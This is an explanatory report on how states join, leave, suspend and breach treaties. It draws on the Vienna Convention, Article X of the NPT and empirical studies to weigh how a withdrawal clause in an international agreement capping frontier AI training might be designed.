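# Withdrawal and Exit Rights in an International AI Agreement

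## Joining, leaving and breaking an international agreement

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. Each state chooses whether to join, because no higher authority can impose a treaty on it. Most treaties also set out how a member may later leave. Lawyers call a lawful, one-sided departure "withdrawal" or "denunciation". It ends that state's membership, but the treaty stays in force for the others.

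The subject matters for artificial intelligence because several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit its most advanced forms. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full example text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until it can proceed safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit and works out how members should loosen or end it, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

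### How a state joins and leaves

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. A government signs the text, which signals support, and later ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament. Only ratification makes the state a party with the full set of duties. Before then, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties between states, requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty may enter into force some time after a state ratifies it, commonly when a set number of states have done so.

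Leaving is simpler. According to Helfer's *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (2019), the foreign minister or another senior official usually writes to the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records) and names the date on which membership will end. Most treaties require six months' or a year's notice but no reasons. The main exceptions are arms control treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article X requires a withdrawing state to explain its decision. During the notice period the state remains bound by all its obligations and may still take back its notice. Its obligations then end, but under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention it remains responsible for what it did as a member.

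States do use withdrawal clauses, but the withdrawals are concentrated in a small share of treaties. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, reports 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral agreements that states registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of those agreements, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any member this way.

The rules on who inside a country may give notice of withdrawal are less settled. Helfer notes that 43 of 190 written constitutions contain rules on leaving treaties, and nearly all of these require the legislature's consent in at least some cases. In other countries, the executive has mostly acted alone. When President Carter gave notice in December 1978 that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, opponents sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case. In 2017, by contrast, a South African court held the government's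 notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court unconstitutional, and the government revoked it. Given the Taiwan case, an AI agreement that included the United States might last only until a president decided to withdraw.

### Other ways of stepping back from a treaty

Russia's exit from the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture is an ordinary withdrawal. Russia joined in 1998 and left on 1 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*. The convention continues for its other members, but its committee no longer has a mandate to inspect places of detention in Russia. Data centre inspectors under an AI agreement would likewise lose their mandate in a country that withdrew, unless the agreement gave them some right to stay.

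Breach means breaking an obligation while still bound by it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia had not left, and Finke records that no state has ever used the convention's exit article. A state that wants to do something an agreement forbids can cheat while remaining a member or leave openly, and the design of the exit clause affects which option looks less harmful to its interests.

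A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its obligations for a time but remains a party. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, its treaty with the United States limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and alleged that the United States was not complying. The treaty has since expired.

Termination ends a treaty for everyone. Any of the five members of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and number of warships, could terminate it by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. A treaty between two states also ends when either one leaves, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did when the United States withdrew in 2002. A treaty with more members stays in force when one leaves, even if membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its terms provide otherwise. The Convention on the Political Rights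 of Women, for example, lapses if it has fewer than six parties. If an AI treaty were built around the United States and China but had other members too, it would legally remain in force after either one left, unless a clause ended it in that case. The remaining members might see little point in it, however.

A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty, declaring that it does not accept some provision or accepts it only in modified form. Bolivia left the UN's main drug convention after its parliament approved withdrawal in 2011, then rejoined with a reservation protecting the chewing of coca leaf. Finke uses "reservation" more loosely, for any later modification of a treaty. An escape clause lets a state that has already joined temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty,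 permits this for some rights during a public emergency.

### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

A treaty's own exit clause takes priority over any general rule. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer explains that an attempt to leave in some other way has no legal effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing.

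Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that contains no exit clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

The vague phrase about a treaty's nature came from a dispute that bears on AI. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who drafted rules for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, wanted the right to leave a treaty to depend on its subject. States could leave treaties on trade, alliances or technical and scientific cooperation, while peace, boundary and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. His colleagues and the later negotiators disagreed over the scheme and settled on the general wording instead. A treaty that capped AI training would look most like a disarmament treaty, which states could not leave under Waldock's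 scheme. If it also promised members shared access to safe AI systems, a government could argue that it was a technical cooperation treaty and that members could therefore leave. Drafters who care whether members can leave would do better to include a withdrawal clause that settles the question.

Article 60 allows parties to terminate or suspend a treaty when another party commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may do either. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do either if they agree unanimously, and their decision may apply to the offender alone or to everyone. Without unanimity, a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations towards all members if the treaty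 is of a kind where one material breach radically changes every member's position.

Disarmament treaties are the standard example of that last kind, and an agreement against building superhuman AI would very probably qualify, since one secret project would endanger all the members. A state that caught a rival running a forbidden project could then lawfully stop complying without withdrawing. It would have to notify the other members of its claim and persuade them that the breach was real, which may be hard when the evidence comes from its own intelligence services.

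Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, is deliberately narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. Finke suggests that members of an AI agreement could meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than they have. But a member could hardly claim not to have foreseen this, since Scher and colleagues already name countries outside the agreement as one of the main threats to it, and any competent negotiator would do the same. Finke recommends an express withdrawal clause for this situation, which is safer.

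The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so the convention's rules bind it only where they also reflect custom, the unwritten law that states create through consistent practice. Helfer calls it an open question whether the rules on exit do, though he cites one scholar who holds that Article 56 has become custom. This uncertainty is another reason to set out the exit rules in the agreement itself.

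### Why some treaties have no exit clause

Exit clauses are common but not universal. Helfer cites a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, who found one in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two states. Almost all the human rights agreements in the sample had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

The UN Charter is the best-known treaty without an exit clause, which its drafters left out on purpose. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had allowed members to leave on two years' notice, and Japan, Germany and Italy used that right in the 1930s. The negotiators at San Francisco in 1945 neither permitted nor forbade withdrawal in the text, but they recorded separately that the organisation would not force a member to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to leave. Indonesia announced its withdrawal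 in 1965 but soon returned, accepted that its absence had been a pause in cooperation, and paid part of the dues for that period.

North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, but failed. The covenant has no exit clause, and the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that this was deliberate, because the same negotiators had put exit clauses in related treaties. The committee added that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, regardless of what their government decides. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, on the grounds that Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allowed North Korea to leave only if every other party agreed. Denmark, for one, refused. North Korea submitted its overdue report to the committee in 2000 and took part in the examination that followed.

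Both states came back, but neither had much to gain by staying away. A government about to build a decisive weapon would have a far stronger motive to do so, and no one has tested Article 56 in such a case.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Inspectors could hope to check the size of a run because the chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds for special control ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

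The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

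Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but they would need two years to reach 10^24. A forbidden run would therefore be very slow for a cheat who stayed under the chip limit.

The draft also bans research that advances general AI capabilities, and it limits the larger permitted runs to an approved list of techniques. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that research continued, a fixed cap on computation would permit steadily more capable models.

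A state that left the agreement would keep much of what these rules control, because the chips are on its own territory. Scher and colleagues chose to allow existing chips under monitoring so that people could keep using today's AI. They concede that this shortens breakout time, the time a state needs to rush to a forbidden capability before others can stop it. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also end the permitted uses.

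Weights are even harder to take back, because they are files that anyone can copy. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have openly released many of them, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using the released ones. The draft limits further training of old models to 10^23 FLOP. That limit would also stop applying to a state that withdrew, which could then start from an existing model and skip much of the work.

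Researchers carry know-how in their heads. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research. A government can forbid them to do certain work while it is a member and put them back on it the day after it leaves. Some of their skills would presumably fade during a long halt, though nobody knows how fast.

### What exists in late 2026

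The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not cap training runs or chips.

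The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the convention still needs at least three ratifications from member states.

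Article 35 of the convention allows a party to withdraw at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect a little over three months after notice. Almost no signatory needs the clause yet, because one that changes its mind can still decline to ratify.

Other arrangements are looser. Scholefield and colleagues note that many international efforts on AI, including the OECD's 2019 principles and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process, rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police"; it is voluntary, and only one government signed it. Axios reported that in the same month the United States and China announced commitments to talk, through a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

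In late 2026, no state was under a binding international limit on frontier AI (systems about as capable as the best in existence), so there was no such limit to withdraw from. The evidence on how exit clauses work in practice therefore comes from treaties on other subjects.

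## Whether an easier exit brings in more members

Many treaty scholars hold that an easier exit brings in more members, because governments commit more readily when they can leave. If the scholars are right, an AI agreement should have a generous withdrawal clause, since it needs the states most reluctant to sign. But every member would have the same right, and an agreement that anyone can leave easily is worth less to those who stay.

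### The insurance argument

The argument that an easier exit brings in more members starts from uncertainty, because a government cannot know what a treaty will be worth to it in ten years. Its economy or its rivals may change, voters may choose leaders with different aims, or an international court may interpret the text more strictly than the negotiators intended.

The government must then consider what it could do if the treaty turned out badly. With no right to leave, it would have to keep complying at a loss or break the treaty. Breaking a treaty invites retaliation and makes other states trust the government less in later negotiations. A cautious government would therefore count the full possible loss when deciding whether to join, and might stay out of a treaty that would probably benefit it.

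A right to withdraw limits that loss. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) stresses that using an exit clause is very different from breaching an agreement. A state that announces its departure and follows the agreed procedure gives other members weaker grounds for punishing it or doubting its word. In a later chapter, *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer likens exit clauses to insurance. Other things being equal, he expects them to bring in more states and let negotiators agree on more demanding duties. For example, a government might accept a lower cap on AI training if it knew it could leave when the cap became unbearable.

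An easier exit may also shorten the negotiations, because a state that expects to be bound by an agreement for decades has reason to hold out for better terms.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made a related argument about escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sometimes come under sudden pressure at home, such as to protect an industry from imports. If a treaty offers no relief, they may break it, but if relief requires nothing in return, they will take it whenever it suits them. Rosendorff and Milner's solution is to make governments give something up when they use the clause, such as by compensating the states it harms. If the amount is right, in Helfer's summary, treaties bend under pressure instead of breaking.

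In practice, states that use an escape clause may neither compensate other members nor face retaliation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, had a clause that let members raise trade barriers temporarily when imports seriously injured their producers. Helfer reports that members used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but that compensation and retaliation had become rare by the end of that period.

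### The risk that others leave

If a state can leave an agreement, its partners can too, and they may do so, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Helfer notes that even if nobody leaves, states that fear their partners may quit have less reason to invest in complying. In an AI agreement, a government would hesitate to close chip factories or move its researchers to other work if it thought a rival might leave two years later.

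Negotiators seem to fit the terms of exit to the kind of problem a treaty addresses. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that treaties tended to have longer notice periods where each member would gain by cheating while the others complied, and longer waiting periods (the time after an agreement starts during which no member may give notice) where a government might later want to go back on its promise. An AI agreement would face both problems, since a member could train a forbidden model in secret and a new government could reject the whole policy.

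The harm a departure does also depends on who receives the treaty's benefits. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, point out that exit clauses do not undermine organisations whose benefits go only to members, because a state that leaves loses them. When the benefits reach everyone, a departing state can keep them and drop its obligations. Protection from dangerous AI would mostly reach everyone, because a halt in the United States and China would also protect countries outside the agreement.

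A laboratory experiment gives some support to the worry about hasty exit. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) paired people in a joint project over several periods. In each period, either partner could choose to work alone. Results depended partly on chance, so neither could be sure how much the other was contributing. They found that people left too often. In the 2017 version, they report that people gave more weight to short-term costs and benefits when the barriers to leaving were lower. Governments deliberate more than people in a laboratory, but members of an AI agreement would also be unsure what their partners were doing.

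### A worked example

Suppose a state thinks a treaty has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +5 to it, compared with staying outside, and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Without a right to leave, joining has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, so the state has no reason to join, although the treaty would probably benefit it.

Now suppose the state can leave once it learns that the treaty has turned out badly, at an exit cost of 3. The exit cost is everything a state loses by leaving, including trade and reputation. Joining is now worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4, so the state joins.

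The other members can leave too. Suppose this state would lose 10 if they left opportunistically, and it estimates the probability of that as *p*. Joining is then worth 3.4 − 10*p*, which falls to 0 when *p* is 34 per cent. At that probability, the right to leave adds nothing to the treaty's appeal, and at any higher probability the state does better to stay out.

Raising the exit cost for everyone changes the value of joining in two ways. Each extra point of exit cost lowers that value by 0.2, because the state expects to incur it in one case out of five. Each percentage point cut from the chance that others leave raises that value by 0.1. A stricter clause therefore makes the treaty more attractive if each extra point of exit cost cuts that chance by more than two percentage points. If an exit cost of 8 reduced the chance from 34 to 10 per cent, joining would be worth 4 − 1.6 − 1 = 1.4,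 and a state that had been indifferent under the easier exit would join.

The benefit of a right to leave also depends on using it in time. Suppose that in half of the bad cases the damage is done before the state can act. Joining is then worth 4 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.7 before counting the risk that others leave, and the state would tolerate at most a 17 per cent chance of their leaving.

The right to leave works as insurance only if leaving would still help when a state needs it to, which is doubtful for an AI agreement. If AI proved safer than expected and the limits were needlessly costly, a state could leave and resume development, so the insurance would work well. But if a rival had secretly built a far more capable system, leaving might come too late to help.

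The example also sets the value of staying outside at zero. If members refused to sell chips to non-parties, that value could be negative, and a state might join even without a right to leave.

### Whether states sign more readily

Few studies have tested whether exit terms affect who joins. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) come closest in their working paper, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. They recorded how much notice 619 environmental agreements from 1994 to 2014 require before a state can leave, and estimated how the notice period affected a state's odds of signing, controlling for the agreement's subject, popularity and other features.

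The table below converts their estimates into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that a state's odds of signing are twice as high as for a similar agreement with exactly twelve months' notice.

| Notice required | Signing, 2004–2014 | Ratifying, 2004–2014 | Signing, 1994–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Less than 12 months | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
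| None stated | 0.57 | 0.65 | 2.4 |

Between 2004 and 2014, agreements with long notice periods did best at attracting members and those with short notice did badly, which is evidence against the idea that an easier exit brings in more members. Peacock and colleagues had predicted this, because states are tempted to leave environmental protection to others, and a long notice period makes it harder for a partner to leave suddenly. States also signed fewer agreements that stated no notice period, some of which may not allow withdrawal at all. This fits the insurance argument better, since it suggests that states want some clear way out.

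The result for long notice is fragile, however. Only about 2 per cent of the agreements, or about a dozen treaties, require more than twelve months' notice, and in the earlier decade states were instead far less likely to sign them. Peacock and colleagues conclude that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties, a handful of popular or unpopular ones are at least as likely to have driven both results. The effect on ratification, which binds a state, is also much smaller than the effect on signature.

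Another difficulty is that states help write the treaties they later sign, so an agreement with a given clause may attract members because they asked for that clause. Peacock and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on states that joined only after an agreement had entered into force. Long notice still raised the odds of signing about fourfold. They caution that this test suits their method poorly because it leaves out most of the membership network their main estimates rely on.

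Familiarity had a steadier effect. A state that had signed four agreements with a particular notice period had about twice the odds of signing another with that period as a state that had signed only one. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the same officials advise on many treaties and come to prefer clauses they know. Some of the apparent appeal of an exit clause may therefore come from habit.

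Evidence from trade supports the insurance argument more directly. Members of the World Trade Organization can impose extra duties on dumped goods, which are exports sold at unfairly low prices, if they have a domestic law for doing so. In 2008, Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found that states with such a law were more likely to join and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, after correcting for the fact that countries planning to join are more likely to pass one.

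Anti-dumping duties relax one obligation for a state that remains a member. The environmental study likewise found that agreements allowing reservations, exceptions or amendments attracted more signatures in the later decade, though fewer in the earlier one. On this evidence, flexible terms might bring members into an AI agreement with less risk than an easy exit would, if negotiators could define exceptions that did not let anyone train a forbidden model.

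### Who asks for a right to leave

Another way to test the insurance argument is to see which states want exit clauses. Daßler and colleagues argue that a state most needs one when it expects other members to outvote it. An organisation's rules change after its founding, and a state without a veto may be bound by decisions it opposed.

In one model, a strong group of states can change the rules and a weak group cannot. Suppose membership is initially worth 5 to the weak states. Without an exit clause, leaving is unlawful and would cost them 3, while escaping duties that the others still honour would gain them 1, so leaving is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The strong states can therefore change the rules at the weak states' expense until membership is also worth −2. The weak states foresee this and refuse to join.

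If the weak states are free to leave, leaving is worth +1 to them. The strong states must therefore let them keep at least that much, so the weak states join. A veto would protect the weak states' full payoff of 5, but the strong states prefer to offer an exit clause because it still lets them change the rules somewhat in their own favour.

The result holds only if the gain from leaving is small. If escaping the duties were worth 6 and membership 5, the weak states would use the exit clause at once, and the strong states would do better not to offer one. The gain from leaving an AI agreement might be that large for a state nearing frontier capability.

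Daßler and colleagues compared these predictions with the founding charters of 264 international organisations created between 1944 and 2014. Exit clauses appeared in 41 per cent of organisations that decided unanimously (39 of 94), 57 per cent of those that used majority voting, and 77 per cent of those where some members' votes counted for more than others'. After adjusting for subject, size and differences in power among the founders, they estimated the likelihood of an exit clause at about 40 per cent under unanimity and almost 70 per cent otherwise. These estimates cover only 171 of the organisations because of missing data.

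The pattern fits the theory, but Daßler and colleagues do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, because founders choose both at the same time. Charters also cannot show which states would have stayed out without an exit clause. Individual negotiations are better evidence of that. Before the European Union's enlargement in 2004, the countries preparing to join campaigned for an explicit right to leave, as protection against later changes in policy. Denmark supported them, as did Britain, which later used the right.

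Exit clauses can have an effect even if states rarely withdraw. In the model, the strong states moderate their demands because the others could leave, so no state leaves. Daßler and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, which found that exit clauses generally did not make departure from international organisations more likely. This is somewhat reassuring about opportunistic exit, but most organisations in the sample do not forbid anything as valuable as a decisive military technology.

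States with more bargaining power often want their partners to have fewer ways out. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) examined 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in another. They calculated that a state giving notice at the first opportunity would remain bound for between six months and 51 years, depending on the treaty. Only 3 per cent of the treaties allowed withdrawal at any time, and 35 per cent allowed it only during a set window, so a government that missed the window had to wait for the next one.

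Huikuri and Shim argue that the country sending the investment largely dictates these terms. It wants to bind the other government, but the same clause will bind it too. They found that democratic investor countries accepted shorter commitments from democratic partners and asked for longer ones from autocratic partners, whose promises they trusted less. The difference is modest. By their main estimates, a fully democratic investor country would agree to a commitment about two and a half years shorter with a fully democratic partner than with a fully autocratic one.

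Experience also made states warier of long commitments. For each claim that investors had already brought against a government, the commitment in its next treaties was about three months shorter. This supports the first step of the insurance argument, that governments fear being locked into a bad bargain.

The investment treaties give less support to the claim that states accept stricter duties when exit is easier. Treaties that left governments less freedom to regulate also tended to have longer commitment periods, which made them harder to leave. One reason may be that a powerful investor country can insist on both strict duties and a long commitment. An easier exit may still help in some negotiations, but states evidently can accept both when the other side has enough to offer.

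Only concluded treaties appear in such data, so Huikuri and Shim first estimated how likely each pair of countries was to sign a treaty and adjusted for that. The adjustment made little difference. It helps explain which exit terms states choose, but not whether different terms would have brought in countries that never signed.

### What carries over to an AI agreement

When governments disagree over exit terms, negotiators usually settle the dispute before the treaty opens for signature or abandon the project. Treaty databases include only the drafts that succeed, so the studies miss treaties that failed because a government disliked the exit terms. They therefore probably understate how much exit terms matter where states care most about them.

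The agreements in the data also had lower stakes than an AI agreement would. Peacock and colleagues see little disadvantage in accepting a 24-month notice period instead of a 12-month one in most environmental agreements. They expect officials to rely on habit in routine decisions and to analyse important ones more carefully. If an agreement limited the most powerful AI systems, heads of government and their military advisers would study the exit clause closely, so familiar wording would be unlikely to double the odds that the United States signed.

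Statistical studies of membership also count every signature equally. That makes sense for a convention on migratory birds, but an AI agreement with 150 members would achieve little if it lacked either the United States or China. Averages over hundreds of small decisions provide very little evidence about whether the exit terms would bring in both countries.

Losing a pivotal member also does more harm when there are few of them. In the worked example, the state lost 10 if others left, and it could tolerate a 34 per cent chance of that. If the United States would lose 40 from China's departure, the tolerable chance falls to 8.5 per cent. Each government would then have good reason to want the other's exit to be hard, but it would have to accept the same terms itself.

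Strong enforcement may also discourage states from joining. In the environmental study, agreements that allowed sanctions or loss of membership for non-compliance had about 85 per cent lower odds of signature in 2004–2014, though no clear effect appeared in the earlier decade. An AI agreement would need inspections and penalties to be credible, so its drafters might have to offer states something in return for accepting them. They could offer an exit clause, but that could weaken enforcement, because a state facing penalties could leave.

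The argument about outvoted states applies mainly to smaller members, because the United States and China would probably refuse to join without a veto over stricter rules. Countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain, might have to accept rules that the two largest powers wrote. A right to leave would give them some protection, and their departure could matter if it let non-parties obtain advanced chips again.

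A veto protects a member from new rules, but not from changes in circumstances. Daßler and colleagues distinguish shocks that hit one member from shocks that hit all members alike. A state that fears being the only one harmed will want its own right to leave, whatever the voting rules. If a shock affects everyone, members can expect the others to want the same adjustment, so a procedure for changing the rules together serves them better than a right to leave.

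Some of the most likely shocks to an AI agreement would affect all members. A non-party might approach frontier capability, or research might show that larger models are safe to build. Negotiators could deal with these shocks by including a relaxation condition, as Finke's proposal does, that loosens the limits for all members at once when it is met. A right to withdraw unilaterally would still matter when the harm falls on one state, for example if a rival cheats and the other members refuse to acknowledge it.

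## Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and who judges the reasons for leaving

A state that wants to leave an agreement because a rival is cheating may not convince any other member. Many arms control treaties address this with a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The best-known example is Article X, paragraph 1, of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Lawyers disagree about whether the withdrawing state is the only judge of those events.

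The NPT has been in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What the paragraph requires

Article X(1) first states that each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", which implies that states have this right even without the treaty. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) connects this phrase with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators thought an exit clause unnecessary and feared that one without these words would imply that the right came only from the treaty.

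Article X lets a party leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, the spread of nuclear weapons, so a trade dispute would not qualify. The clause also refers to past harm ("have jeopardized"), so a danger that might arise later does not clearly count. Brazil proposed adding circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's interests, but the other negotiators did not adopt its wording.

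Article X's other requirements are procedural. A withdrawing state must give three months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto. The notice must describe the extraordinary events that the state "regards as" having jeopardised its interests.

### The origin of the wording

The NPT's negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans and British had wanted a stricter clause in that treaty. Their draft of August 1962 listed grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and a test by a non-party that might endanger the leaving state's security. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation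 Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), the draft also let a state that wanted to leave ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

At the Moscow talks on 17 July 1963, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opposed any exit clause, arguing that it would make the treaty look weaker to the public. The British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But the State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records him pointing out that both sides already had reservations. The Soviet Union would reconsider its position if France went on testing, and the United States was worried about China. A clause requiring notice would at least prevent a sudden departure.

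The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, also needed the Senate to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote. He called the exit clause "absolutely essential" for that approval, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, and warned that senators would otherwise attach a reservation that the Soviets would like even less. In 1963, senators wanted the clause so that the United States could resume testing if China tested. Nielsen and Simpson find it unclear why the Senate later insisted on an exit clause in the NPT.

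Gromyko then offered a clause based on "extraordinary circumstances". Officials in Washington thought this "totally illusory" because any party could cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). Harriman proposed that only a nuclear explosion in one of the banned environments should justify withdrawal, and only for a limited time afterward. Gromyko refused any wording that mentioned violations or explosions because it would point a finger at particular states. He said any state was free to leave and explain its reasons. But he added that everyone would understand the broad wording to refer to explosions (State Department, *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*).

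A day later, he agreed that the circumstances should relate to the contents of the treaty, according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. On 22 July, the two sides settled the rest by adjusting the translation, so that the English text would refer to "subject matter" and "extraordinary events" while the Russian text stayed unchanged, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

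The negotiators considered listing grounds for withdrawal and holding a conference to assess them, but dropped both ideas. This is strong evidence that under the test ban treaty each state judges its own reasons for leaving. In October 1964 China tested a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, the event that had most worried the Americans, but the United States did not leave the treaty.

When American and Soviet officials drafted the NPT, they kept the sentence from the test ban treaty and added requirements to notify the Security Council and state the reasons for leaving. The clause also helped reassure West Germany and Italy, which did not want to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely when NATO might one day dissolve. Nielsen and Simpson report that the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal. Neither event is itself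 a spread of nuclear weapons, so even one of the treaty's sponsors interpreted "subject matter" loosely.

### Self-judgement or outside review

In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue that the additions changed the clause's meaning. Bunn had served on the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Both hold that the conditions bind the leaving state, and that the parties required notice to the Security Council so that it could police withdrawals. They say the Council could delay or stop a withdrawal that threatened peace, impose sanctions, or require the state to give up nuclear material it had acquired as a member.

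At the Geneva disarmament talks in 1968, Brazil objected that requiring a departing state to notify the Security Council and state its reasons would limit withdrawal more than the test ban had. The Soviet delegate answered that the treaty's effectiveness was bound up with the Council's powers. Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT on opposite sides, quote more of the debate. The American delegate said it was important for the Council to discuss a situation that could affect peace, and the Soviet delegate said the Council would do its work better if it heard the reasons directly from the departing state. In these passages, neither delegate claimed that the Council could rule the reasons inadequate.

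Bunn and Timerbaev also cite Egypt's statement that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power". But Egypt said this in March 1966, well before the American and Soviet delegations presented their joint drafts in August 1967. The statement shows what Egypt wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what the parties agreed to.

Nielsen and Simpson take a middle position, concluding that the leaving state decides what counts as an extraordinary event but may not act arbitrarily. The Security Council may review and judge the state's grounds, but it has no veto. Nielsen and Simpson borrow a phrase from Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations and called the additions a "brake on hasty withdrawal action".

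The better reading of Article X is that the withdrawing state judges its own reasons for leaving. The clause refers to the state's opinion twice, in "if it decides" and "it regards as", and names no one who may overrule that opinion. The Security Council has wide powers to act against threats to peace, but they come from the UN Charter, so it could order a state to stop building nuclear weapons whether or not that state had ever joined the NPT. Article X gives the Council only three months' notice and a written explanation.

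The conditions still have some effect. If a government cited a trade dispute as its reason for leaving, the other parties could argue that it had not met the terms of Article X and was therefore still a member under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention. But there is no procedure for settling the argument, so some states might treat the government as a member and others might not.

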